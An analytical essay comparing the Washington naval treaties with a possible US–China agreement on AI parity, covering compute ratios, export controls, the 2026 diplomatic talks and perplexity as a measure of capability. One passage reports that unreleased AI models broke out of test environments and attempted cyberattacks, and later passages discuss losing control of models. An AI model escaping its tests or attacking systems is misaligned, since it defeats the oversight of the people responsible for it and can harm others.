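Goddard, one of the reviewers in Taliaferro, Anderson and colleagues (2012), *Roundtable, Volume IV, No. 4*, objects that strategy is the main cause in Kupchan's own account of the British and Americans. Britain was in relative decline and faced threats in several places, so it gave up the western hemisphere. Talk of an Anglo-Saxon bond may have helped win British public support for this policy without causing it.

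The timing supports Goddard. Race and language did not change between 1902 and 1941, so they cannot explain why Japan went from ally to enemy. Schake (2017) argues in *A Tale of Two Hegemons*, an excerpt from the book *Safe Passage*, that Britain and America came to see themselves as uniquely alike in the late nineteenth century, but that this feeling had faded by about 1920. If so, it was weakest in the decade when the naval quarrel was at its worst, which is another reason to doubt that a sense of likeness kept the peace.

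Kinship may still have affected how the British interpreted what others did. When Japan and the United States both refused to help at Shanghai in 1927, the British attributed Japan's refusal to a plot but America's only to timidity. Race also contributed to Japanese resentment, because the British Empire had helped keep a racial equality clause out of the League Covenant in 1919 and several Dominions restricted Japanese immigration.

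An explanation based on democracy fits the timing better, since political parties governed Japan for most of the 1920s, when its relations with Britain were tolerable. But the army invaded Manchuria while a party government was still in office. Kupchan also finds that autocracies can keep the peace with one another if their leaders show restraint.

### Rank

The treaties gave the United States equality with Britain and gave Japan three-fifths. Hall calls the 5:3 ratio "a disastrous mistake". It offended the Japanese and isolated the leaders who had accepted it. It also failed to give Britain and America the upper hand in the western Pacific, because Japan had insisted on the freeze on bases in return for accepting the ratio. Balfour had admitted at Washington that the ratio was not based on any exact calculation of need.

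Japan's inferior rank passes both tests, because America was granted parity and the ranking came before the hostility. It explains the Fleet Faction's anger well. It explains less about the expansion in China, because the army began that expansion and no treaty limited the army's size. The 1930 treaty gave Japan better terms for its smaller ships, yet the Fleet Faction opposed it more fiercely than the first.

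Britain could hardly have offered Japan what it offered the United States. Britain gave up little by conceding parity to the Americans in the 1920s, because Congress did not pay for the ships, whereas Japan built everything it was allowed. Japan could also keep its whole fleet near home while Britain had to divide its own, so equal totals would have meant Japanese supremacy in East Asia. Simon's idea was to grant Japan equal status in words while keeping the old ratio in practice. This might have had a chance in 1922 or 1930, when Japan still had ministers who could have defended it.

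### Admirals and ministers

In 1929 and 1930 the British, American and Japanese governments all overruled their naval advisers. The British and American admirals protested but gave way, while in Japan the argument became a constitutional crisis, and the officers who had lost it took over the navy within three years.

This difference came before Japan left the treaties and largely explains why it did, but it came too late to explain why Britain and Japan had started to distrust each other in China. It was also partly a result of the treaties, because the fight over ratification gave the Fleet Faction its political cause. Hall argues that naval limitation hastened the polarisation of Japanese politics.

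### Enemies

Britain and the United States kept the peace through the 1920s without a common enemy, and they settled their cruiser quarrel in 1930, before Japan or Germany was a serious threat. By 1936 both countries were worried about Japan and Germany, and their navies had begun to co-operate. Shared enemies explain this later friendship, but they emerged too late to explain the earlier peace.

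Common enemies mattered more to the alliance with Japan. Russia had brought the two countries together in 1902, and Germany kept them together after 1914. By 1919 neither was a danger in the Far East. When tension grew between Japan and the Soviet Union in 1933, some in London hoped a common enemy might revive the friendship, but by then Britain itself feared Germany and Japan.

### What the treaties could do

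Hall judges that naval limits could not settle political conflicts but could keep some from getting worse. His example is Britain and America, which had many other disputes, including Irish independence, Middle Eastern oil, tariffs and South American trade. None of these was worth a war, but a race to build cruisers would have made each of them harder to manage, and the treaties removed that race.

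They also let Britain treat later disagreements calmly. In June 1934 the Admiralty told the Americans that it again wanted 70 cruisers. The American delegates were "greatly surprised and shocked", since Roosevelt wanted all navies to shrink by a fifth, and the talks broke down within weeks. Hall writes that all the old antagonism returned. But neither country began building warships to compete with the other, and within two years they had signed a new treaty that set no limit on the size of either fleet.

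The treaties could limit the number of battleships, but the dispute with Japan was about who would control China.

### When was the transition?

Theorists of power transition disagree about when the United States overtook Britain, and the date affects whether naval parity could have helped keep the peace. A. F. K. Organski set out the theory in *World Politics* (1958), arguing that war is most likely when a rising state catches up with the leading one and is dissatisfied with the international order the leader has built. On his account, the United States overtook Britain peacefully because it was broadly satisfied with that order. Graham Allison's *Destined for War* (2017) lists sixteen cases in five centuries of a rising power challenging a ruling one. Twelve ended in war, and the American challenge to Britain is one of the four that did not. Allison treats Japan as a rising power in two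 of the twelve, first against China and Russia and later against the United States.

| | Date of the change between Britain and America | Naval parity (1922–30) came |
|---|---|---|
| Organski | late nineteenth century, when American output passed Britain's | decades later |
| Kupchan | 1895–1906, when the two became reconciled | after the reconciliation |
| Allison | early twentieth century | at the end or afterwards |
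| Hall | 1916–36, when the American fleet caught up | in the middle |
| Schake | complete in 1945, when America took over the leading role | before the end |

Organski and Kupchan date the transition early, so on their view the danger would have mostly passed before anyone proposed a ratio, and the treaties would have settled the details of an existing peace. Hall and Schake date it later, which puts the treaties in the middle of the transition, where they may have helped it along. The earlier dates fit the diplomacy better, because Britain had stopped planning to fight for the western hemisphere by 1906. The later dates fit the naval evidence better, because admirals nearly came to blows in 1919 and Churchill privately denied in 1927 that war was unthinkable, which would be odd if the matter had been settled twenty years earlier. Most likely, the early concessions removed the causes of war,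 and the treaties dealt with a rivalry over rank that could have created new ones.

Organski's idea of satisfaction is useful but hard to measure. Japan looks dissatisfied partly because it later went to war. In the 1920s the United States rejected the League, disputed Britain's right of blockade, demanded an equal fleet and pressed Britain to end its alliance with Japan, while Japan signed the treaties and joined the League. An observer in 1925 could easily have mistaken the United States for the more dissatisfied power. The best evidence available at the time was about territory, since Japan had made claims on China in 1915 and the United States had made none on the British Empire. Japan also fits Organski's theory poorly because it attacked Britain without having caught up with it. Its economy was much smaller than Britain's, and its advantage was confined to East Asia.

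Schake thinks the peaceful outcome was very unlikely because it depended on things nobody controlled, including the timing of political reform in both countries, the alliances forming in Europe and international crises. She concludes that future transitions will probably not be peaceful unless the declining power strongly believes that the rising one shares its interests and values. Even then, she expects the new leader to remake the international order in its own image, as the United States did.

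### If Britain had renewed the alliance

Many people in Britain and Japan looked back on their alliance as a golden age after it ended, especially in the troubled 1930s, according to *The Anglo-Japanese alliance and international politics in Asia, 1902–23*. Could the two countries have stayed friends if Britain had renewed the alliance in 1921?

The events of 1927 offer the best argument that renewing the Anglo-Japanese alliance could have kept relations with Japan from turning hostile. If the alliance had still obliged the two governments to consult, the British might have learned that the Japanese government was paralysed rather than scheming. Renewal would also have spared Japan's moderates a humiliation. In May 1927 Tanaka Giichi, the new Prime Minister, told the British ambassador that the alliance was gone but its spirit remained.

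But the alliance had not stopped Japan from making its demands on China in 1915. The officers who seized Manchuria in 1931 ignored their own government, so they were very unlikely to have listened to Britain's. By then Britain had also decided to work with Chinese nationalism. In December 1926 it had promised to negotiate an end to foreign privileges in China once the country had an effective government. If the alliance had continued, Britain would have had to choose between keeping that promise and supporting Japan, probably in 1928 and certainly in 1931.

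The American reaction was the larger problem. NACBS, an association of historians of Britain, quotes a War Office letter of February 1920 saying that any understanding with Japan must not embarrass relations with America "in the smallest degree". An alliance on those terms would have been worthless to Japan in a quarrel with the United States, the one it most feared. Stronger terms would have given Congress a reason to build against both the British and Japanese fleets, and there might have been no Washington treaty. Renewing the alliance would probably have delayed Britain's break with Japan by a few years and made its relations with the United States more dangerous in the 1920s.

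### Two connected cases

There are at least seven possible causes and only two cases to test them on. Comparing the outcomes alone cannot separate the causes, because most of them fit both cases. The United States was democratic, English-speaking, economically indispensable, equal in rank and uninterested in British territory, and by the mid-1930s Japan was none of these. The order of events is evidence against race and language, which never changed, and against common enemies, which appeared too late to explain the peace with America. Territorial aims remain the best explanation of the hostility with Japan, and the loss of civilian control remains the best explanation of Japan's exit from the treaties. It is still unclear how much economic dependence contributed to the peace with America.

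The two cases were also connected, because some of the goodwill that kept the peace in the Atlantic came at Japan's expense. Britain dropped the Japanese alliance partly to please the United States, and in 1934 it gave up the chance of a separate bargain with Tokyo partly for the same reason. Chamberlain warned that an Anglo-American combination would drive Japan toward Germany. Japan signed a pact with Germany late in 1936, although Britain and America had formed no such combination.

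## Could an agreed parity manage a shift in AI leadership between the United States and China?

By early December 2026 the United States and China had agreed to talk about AI and to warn each other about accidents, but not to limit what either builds. An AI treaty on the naval model would set the same ceiling for both countries even though one is ahead, as the Washington treaty did for battleships. Its success would depend partly on whether China can catch up without a treaty, and partly on whether anyone can define equality in AI better than the admirals defined it in cruisers.

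### The American lead

American AI companies are six months to a year ahead of Chinese ones, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *How to Reach an AI Arms Control Deal With China*. Chris McGuire, who wrote it, led US–China AI policy on President Biden's National Security Council. Before a summit in Beijing in the spring of 2026, he had put the lead at eight months in *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China* and written that AI models double in capability every four months. Those figures would make the best American models about four times as capable as the best Chinese ones, though there is no agreed unit for capability.

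The American advantage in compute, the processing power used to train and run AI models, looks larger. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, published on 2 December 2026, compares the compute installed in the United States with all the compute available to Chinese firms. It projects a ratio of six or seven to one in 2027 unless Washington tightens its controls. AI Frontiers' *The Right Way to Sell Chips to China* put the ratio between nine and twelve to one earlier in 2026. McGuire estimated that China would produce only about 2 per cent as much AI compute as American firms in 2026, but that estimate excludes the American chips that Chinese companies buy, rent abroad or smuggle.

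If both countries tripled their compute every year, the one with a sixth of the other's compute would be about 20 months behind. Chinese developers are only six to twelve months behind in what their models can do, so they must be making up some of the difference in other ways. They may have found efficient methods of their own, and McGuire also accuses them of "distillation attacks", which means copying the abilities of American models by training on those models' answers.

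Washington decides which American chips China may buy. The most advanced it allows is the H200, from the second tier of Nvidia's range. In January 2026, according to AI Frontiers, the Trump administration released rules that would let Chinese customers buy up to half as many H200s as American customers bought. This set a ratio of a kind, but China had not agreed to it, and few orders followed. In AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent attributes the "paucity of orders" to China's wish to build its own chips, though he thinks it is probably many years behind in doing so.

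On 16 November the Commerce Department tightened the rules again. According to Rhodium Group, the department stopped Chinese developers from renting American compute in overseas data centres, required licences for exports to five more countries where chips were likely to be diverted, and restricted Chinese chip designers' access to foreign factories. A week later it blacklisted Megaspeed, a Singapore firm under investigation for supplying American compute to Chinese customers. Rhodium Group then estimated how two American policies would change the ratio.

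| American policy | US-to-China compute, 2027 | 2030, if Chinese chip production grows slowly | 2030, if it grows quickly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Let Chinese firms rent compute through large American cloud companies | 7 to 1 | 5 to 1 | 3 to 1 |
| Enforce controls strictly and end H200 sales | 12 to 1 | 17 to 1 | 5 to 1 |

China does not match American compute by 2030 on any of these paths. If the ratio kept falling after 2030 at the same rate as on the path most favourable to China, the two countries would have equal compute around 2034. In 1921, American shipyards needed three years to overtake Britain in modern battleships.

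### The talks of 2026

By September 2026, unreleased models had broken out of test environments inside American AI companies and attempted cyberattacks, and the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI had called for slower development. Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reports that the American and Chinese governments held their first AI dialogue of the Trump presidency that month, as part of their regular trade talks. President Xi Jinping then made a state visit to Washington from 23 to 25 September.

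Both governments published the result, and *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both texts. The governments agreed to set up a dialogue on risks and benefits, hold the next exchange in or by November, and open a channel for reporting AI incidents. The White House called it the "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", using President Trump's preferred name for the technology. It told reporters that both leaders had agreed on that term, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, but the Chinese State Council's text uses "AI" throughout.

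On 10 November, Bessent said the dialogue's agenda would include how to assess advanced models before deployment and how to keep them under human oversight, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Plan AI Incident Channel for Advanced Models* (2026). EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported that, a week later, the two governments had still not said who would staff the channel or what would happen after a warning.

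Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The most detailed account of what they agreed on AI came from Bessent, who said in a television interview the next day that both sides accepted that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved" (AsiaOne). *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) points out that neither government has explained how this would work. A commander who approves a machine-generated list of targets might satisfy this requirement. *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (BigGo Finance, 2026) reports a wider agreement on "minimum guardrails" for AI safety, but Bessent mentioned neither that agreement nor a session of the new dialogue in his account of the summit.

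The two leaders also wanted different things from the Shenzhen talks. Trump opposed global rules that might constrain AI, while Xi asked for coordination on safety (EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026)). A month earlier Wang Yi, the Chinese foreign minister, had proposed that the two countries "jointly discuss globally applicable rules and standards" (Xinhua's *China's top diplomat calls for China-U.S. joint efforts on AI development, governance* (2026)). Trump and Xi left their disputes over chips and export controls unresolved, according to Ng's *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (2026). They are due to meet again in Miami in mid-December.

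### Whether to bargain now

These agreements do not limit either country. Lonergan (2026), in *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*, classes them as confidence-building measures, voluntary steps that help rivals understand each other and avoid accidental escalation. They do not restrain research or change the balance between the two countries, and they include no way to verify or enforce compliance. Lonergan considers them worth having because both countries are adding AI to military systems that might one day affect the use of nuclear weapons. On this view, a warning channel is useful whichever country is ahead, and a dispute over ratios could only hinder it.

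McGuire thinks the two countries will eventually need a real agreement but cannot reach one yet. Both governments care about the risks of AI but care more about leading, and China still believes it can win. McGuire therefore thinks Washington should widen its lead until Beijing gives up hope of winning. In the spring McGuire calculated that closing the gaps in export controls could extend the American lead from eight months to 18 or 24. China would then have little leverage, but it would welcome even modest limits on American AI, and it would keep its promises for fear that superior American models would detect any cheating. The only alternatives McGuire saw were to let China catch up and hope for good faith, or to wait for an AI equivalent of the Cuban Missile Crisis.

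Simon Goldstein and Peter Salib start from the opposite belief about China. They argue in *How to Make an AI Deal With China* (2026) that it will never accept an agreement on the pace of AI development that leaves it permanently in second place, so the United States must be ready to use "the threat of throttling" to get a deal that binds both countries. The obvious things to throttle are chips and rented compute, which McGuire also wants to cut off. But a threat helps in bargaining only if Washington is prepared to withdraw it once China signs, and McGuire would keep the controls and refuse to discuss them in the dialogue.

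China has shown little interest in buying H200s. The less it relies on American chips, the less it has to fear from losing them, so a threat to cut them off may be more effective now than in 2030.

Both proposals depend on whether Beijing would ever accept less than equality, and Chinese commentators do not sound ready to. In Qi (2026), *US AI 'slow down vs no moratorium' is not real conflict*, published by the state-owned Global Times, Chinese experts dismiss the American debate over slowing AI as a disagreement about how best to contain China. This is weak evidence, because state media would probably publish the same thing whatever the government privately intended, and Japan's experience after 1922 is a better guide.

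### Has a leading state ever given up its lead by treaty?

McGuire supports the case for waiting by arguing that no leading state has ever signed an arms agreement that made it "cede its overall strategic advantage", and that no state that was behind has accepted limits on a critical technology "before that state had concluded the race was lost". The examples are mostly American and Soviet. The SALT II, START and New START treaties set identical limits for countries that were already about equal. The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles was lopsided, since the Soviet Union destroyed 1,846 missiles and the United States 846, but by then Mikhail Gorbachev had decided that his country could not afford to keep competing.

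The Washington treaty is hard to fit into this pattern because part of the claim fails whichever country counts as the leader. In 1921 Britain had more capital ships in service, but the United States was building a fleet that would overtake Britain's. If Britain was the leader, it gave up its lead by treaty, and the United States, which was behind, accepted limits when it had every reason to think it was winning. If the United States was the leader because of what it could build, it gave up its coming supremacy for equality.

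McGuire could answer that Britain and the United States were already at parity in 1921, because Britain's existing fleet was balanced by America's capacity to build ships. That description is reasonable, but it counts ships that did not yet exist. If expected strength counts toward parity, then a China that looked likely to draw level by 2034 might count as America's equal some years earlier, and a treaty between them would have a precedent.

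McGuire could also say that Britain, like the Soviet Union in 1987, signed because it could not win a race. The Cabinet thought something close to this, but Britain still had the larger fleet when it signed. The rule would then be that a leading state will accept equality if it expects to be overtaken, which is weaker than McGuire's version but more useful. For AI, the question becomes whether Washington expects China to overtake it. Bessent, who thinks China is years behind in chips, evidently does not.

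John Ferris holds that Britain kept its naval supremacy in practice because the treaty left cruisers alone. If he is right, more of McGuire's claim would be correct, and American negotiators could infer that a leader might concede equality in one measure of AI while staying ahead in another.

Japan fits McGuire's pattern best of the three, and its example counts against the policy. Admiral Kato Tomosaburo accepted the lower ratio because he thought Japan could not afford a race, which is what McGuire wants Beijing to conclude. Less than thirteen years later, after officers who resented the ratio had taken over the navy, Japan gave notice that it would leave. If China signed an AI agreement because it despaired of competing, the agreement could end once China regained hope. It may still last long enough if the dangerous period is short, and McGuire could reply that Japan left because nobody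 was strong enough to make it stay.

### Who stands where Britain stood?

Like Britain in 1921, the United States has the lead and would have to concede it, but its industrial position is much closer to America's at that time. Britain gave way to a country that made about four times as much steel and could outbuild it whenever Congress chose to pay. China has perhaps a sixth of America's compute, and Rhodium Group estimates that it will still have no more than a third in 2030. Charles Evans Hughes could threaten to finish battleships already under construction, but Xi has no comparable threat to make, at least in chips.

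China therefore looks more like Japan, a rising power in Asia that was behind in both ships and shipbuilding capacity. The closest naval equivalent of an AI parity treaty would have been offering Japan the same 525,000 tons that Britain and America allowed themselves. They never considered it, because it would have given Japan control of East Asia.

The comparison with Japan is far from exact. China has a much larger economy relative to the United States than Japan had, and its models are closer to American ones in capability than its compute would suggest. Compute may also be a worse guide to power than steel was, because better methods could cut the compute a model needs far more than better design could cut the steel in a battleship. If Chinese researchers found a method that needed a tenth of the processing power, they could overtake the United States without building anything.

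### Equal in what?

A parity treaty needs a unit of measurement. The most likely candidates are the amount of compute, the ability of the models and how fast they improve, and each would affect the American lead differently. The table assumes that Chinese developers are six to twelve months behind, that both countries would otherwise improve at the same speed, and that nobody cheats.

| Agreement | When China reaches America's present level | How far behind it is then |
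|---|---|---|
| None | after 6 to 12 months | 6 to 12 months |
| Equal compute | after 6 to 12 months, or sooner if it gains compute | by whatever part of the gap is due to know-how |
| The same ceiling on ability, set at America's present level | after 6 to 12 months | not at all |
| The same pace, at half the present speed | after 12 to 24 months | 12 to 24 months |

**Equal compute** would require agreement on where to set the ceiling. If the ceiling matched China's present total, and the United States had six times as much, the United States would have to switch off five-sixths of its AI computing. Hughes offered a cut of about 63 per cent in 1921, but many of the ships to be scrapped were unfinished, whereas the data centres have paying customers. If the ceiling matched America's total, the United States would give up only its future growth, and China would be allowed to grow to six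 times its present total.

That permission would mean little while Washington controlled the supply of chips. In the early 1930s the United States had a similar right to equality in cruisers, but did not use it because Congress would not pay for the ships. China would find its position more irritating, since the country that had granted it equality would also be keeping it from catching up. Equal compute probably requires a bargain over export controls. McGuire wants that subject kept out of the talks, but Chinese diplomats raised it in 2024, at the only such dialogue under Biden.

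A treaty could instead limit the compute used to train any one model. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, propose such an agreement, led by the United States and China, to halt dangerous advances while leaving people free to use present AI. Equality is a by-product, because the same limit on a training run applies to a country with one data centre and a country with a hundred. The richer country could still run more experiments and serve more users. Its researchers could also get more from each permitted run as methods improved, which is presumably why the proposal restricts dangerous research as well.

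**An equal ceiling on ability** is the only one of these designs that reliably closes the gap. The leader stops at the ceiling while the follower catches up, so an eight-month lead disappears in eight months. Hughes's ten-year halt in battleship building worked similarly. If the two governments later raised the ceiling for both countries at once, they would start the next stage level. If each country could instead pass the ceiling as soon as it had proved its safeguards, the one with better safety research would go first, and a gap might open again.

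**An equal pace** preserves the lead. If both countries slowed from doubling capability every four months to every eight, American models would still be about four times as capable as Chinese ones, and China would need 16 months to reach America's level at the signing. Goldstein and Salib expect China to refuse this arrangement. It applies the same rule to both countries but keeps China behind, just as letting each navy grow by 5 per cent a year would have kept Japan behind Britain.

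American companies that slowed down alone would soon lose their advantage. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, proposed making developers wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. If each wait delayed the American side by its full length, four waits of 60 days or three of 90 would use up an eight-month lead. According to Rhodium Group, people who share Amodei's fears conclude from this that the United States can safely pace itself only if something also slows China down.

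Chips are the easiest thing to count, because they are physical objects that an inspector could look for, but counting them is also the least informative measure. The Megaspeed affair suggests how many can go unaccounted for. Each government fears the other's AI ability, and attempts to measure that have already caused disagreement.

### Perplexity and the yardstick

On 30 November 2026 Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. The companies would raise each limit only after showing that they had adequate safeguards (The Next Web, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*). Altman and Brockman offered a suggestion from OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, to base the limits on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text.

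To calculate perplexity, a tester gives a model a passage and records the probability it assigned to each word based on the preceding words. The perplexity is one divided by the geometric mean of those probabilities. A model that gave every correct word a one in ten chance would have a perplexity of 10, as if it were choosing at random among ten words. Better models have lower perplexity, so a ceiling on ability would set a minimum perplexity.

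Jared Kaplan of Anthropic replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. Kaplan published Anthropic's figures and offered to collaborate, but argued that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game. Kaplan also argued that using it would push companies towards reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and developers reward its successes. This training can make a model much better at writing software or running experiments without making it any better at predicting text.

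After the naval powers limited battleships, they competed in cruisers. A limit on perplexity would probably shift money and researchers similarly, toward work on whatever perplexity doesn't measure.

The result would also depend on the choice of text. For example, an American model might score 8 on English and 12 on Chinese, while a Chinese model scores 10 on English and 9 on Chinese, with lower scores being better. On a test split equally between the two languages, the Chinese model would do slightly better, with a geometric mean of 9.5 against 9.8. If three-quarters of the test were in English, the American model would do better, with 8.9 against 9.7. Both governments could work this out before agreeing to a test, just as each navy could work out which cruiser formula would suit its ships.

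In some ways the AI companies are ahead of the diplomats of 1929, who announced a yardstick that did not yet exist. Perplexity can already be measured, and Kaplan published Anthropic's results within four days of the proposal. But OpenAI and Anthropic, two American competitors, cannot agree on the measure, and Chinese companies had no part in the exchange. Persuading Beijing to accept it will be harder still.

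Britain and America avoided the problem by agreeing on the fleets first and then choosing a formula that fit them. The United States and China could do the same with AI if each named the models it could tolerate in the other's hands. However, the naval formula only had to persuade voters that the two fleets were equal, and an error of a few cruisers put nobody in danger. An AI limit would also have to keep models below the level at which people lose control of them, and a limit that satisfied both governments might still be too high for that.

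### The case for parity

The best argument for parity starts from that danger. If companies can lose control of their own models, a country that is eight months ahead will meet the problem eight months sooner. Its lead doesn't protect it, and fear of losing that lead discourages it from stopping to check its models. A ceiling would protect both countries, and equality might persuade the weaker one to accept it. The Center for American Progress argues that joint pacing requires mutual self-interest but not mutual trust. Britain and the United States had little trust in each other in 1921, and each signed because the alternative was an expensive race.

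The United States might also give up less than it seems by agreeing to equality. Britain kept its lead in cruisers for years after conceding equality, because the Americans were slow to build. If China valued equal rank for its own sake, as many Americans did then, Washington could offer an equal limit on compute, knowing that China would take years to reach it.

Timing also matters, because a leader that bargains early can trade away an advantage it may soon lose, as Britain did in 1921. Rhodium Group's estimates of the American advantage in 2030 range from 17 to 1 down to 3 to 1. Much of the difference depends on how quickly Chinese factories learn to make chips, which Washington can slow but not control.

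### The case against

Opponents of parity can reply that even a small breach of an AI treaty might be decisive. A battleship took years to build, in a dock that any attaché could see. Japan hid about 3,000 tons in each of its newest heavy cruisers, but this did not let it overturn the naval balance before anyone could respond. In AI, a few months of secret work would be enough to recreate the present American lead or to put China ahead by as much.

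How much cheating would matter depends on what Rhodium Group calls recursive self-improvement, the use of AI to build better AI. Models cannot yet produce their own successors without human help, but they may be close. If the first country to reach that point pulled away, a government that gained six months by cheating could win permanently, and no sensible rival would rely on a treaty it could not check. If the effects came gradually, as Nvidia's former chief executive Jensen Huang and others expect, a government would gain less by cheating and its rival would have time to respond.

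McGuire believes that nobody could verify an agreement with China on AI safety, and that China would be unlikely to keep it. NIPP (2026) argues that Beijing wants arms control for AI because it intends to cheat while the rule of law makes the United States comply. McGuire, by contrast, describes China as deeply sceptical of arms control. Wang Yi's call for common rules could reflect either the motive NIPP suspects or a sincere wish for safety. It is a fair point, though, that a treaty binds a government more tightly when its newspapers, courts and legislature can expose a breach.

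The political quarrel between the United States and China is worse than the one between Britain and the United States was. Britain and the United States could accept naval parity because neither wanted territory that the other would fight for. NIPP states that China is planning to invade Taiwan, which the United States helps to arm. Even if that overstates Chinese intentions, the dispute over Taiwan is real, and it resembles Britain's dispute with Japan over China more than any between Britain and the United States. Parity in AI would strengthen China's position on Taiwan without settling the dispute.

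The case against agreed parity is stronger for now, mainly because the United States does not expect to be overtaken and has no reliable way to check what China builds. These reasons weigh more against equal power than against equal rules. In the spring, McGuire thought that control of nuclear weapons was probably the only military use of AI that both countries would agree to limit. If Bessent described the Shenzhen understanding accurately, they had accepted a broader limit by November, though it so far has no text against which to judge violations.
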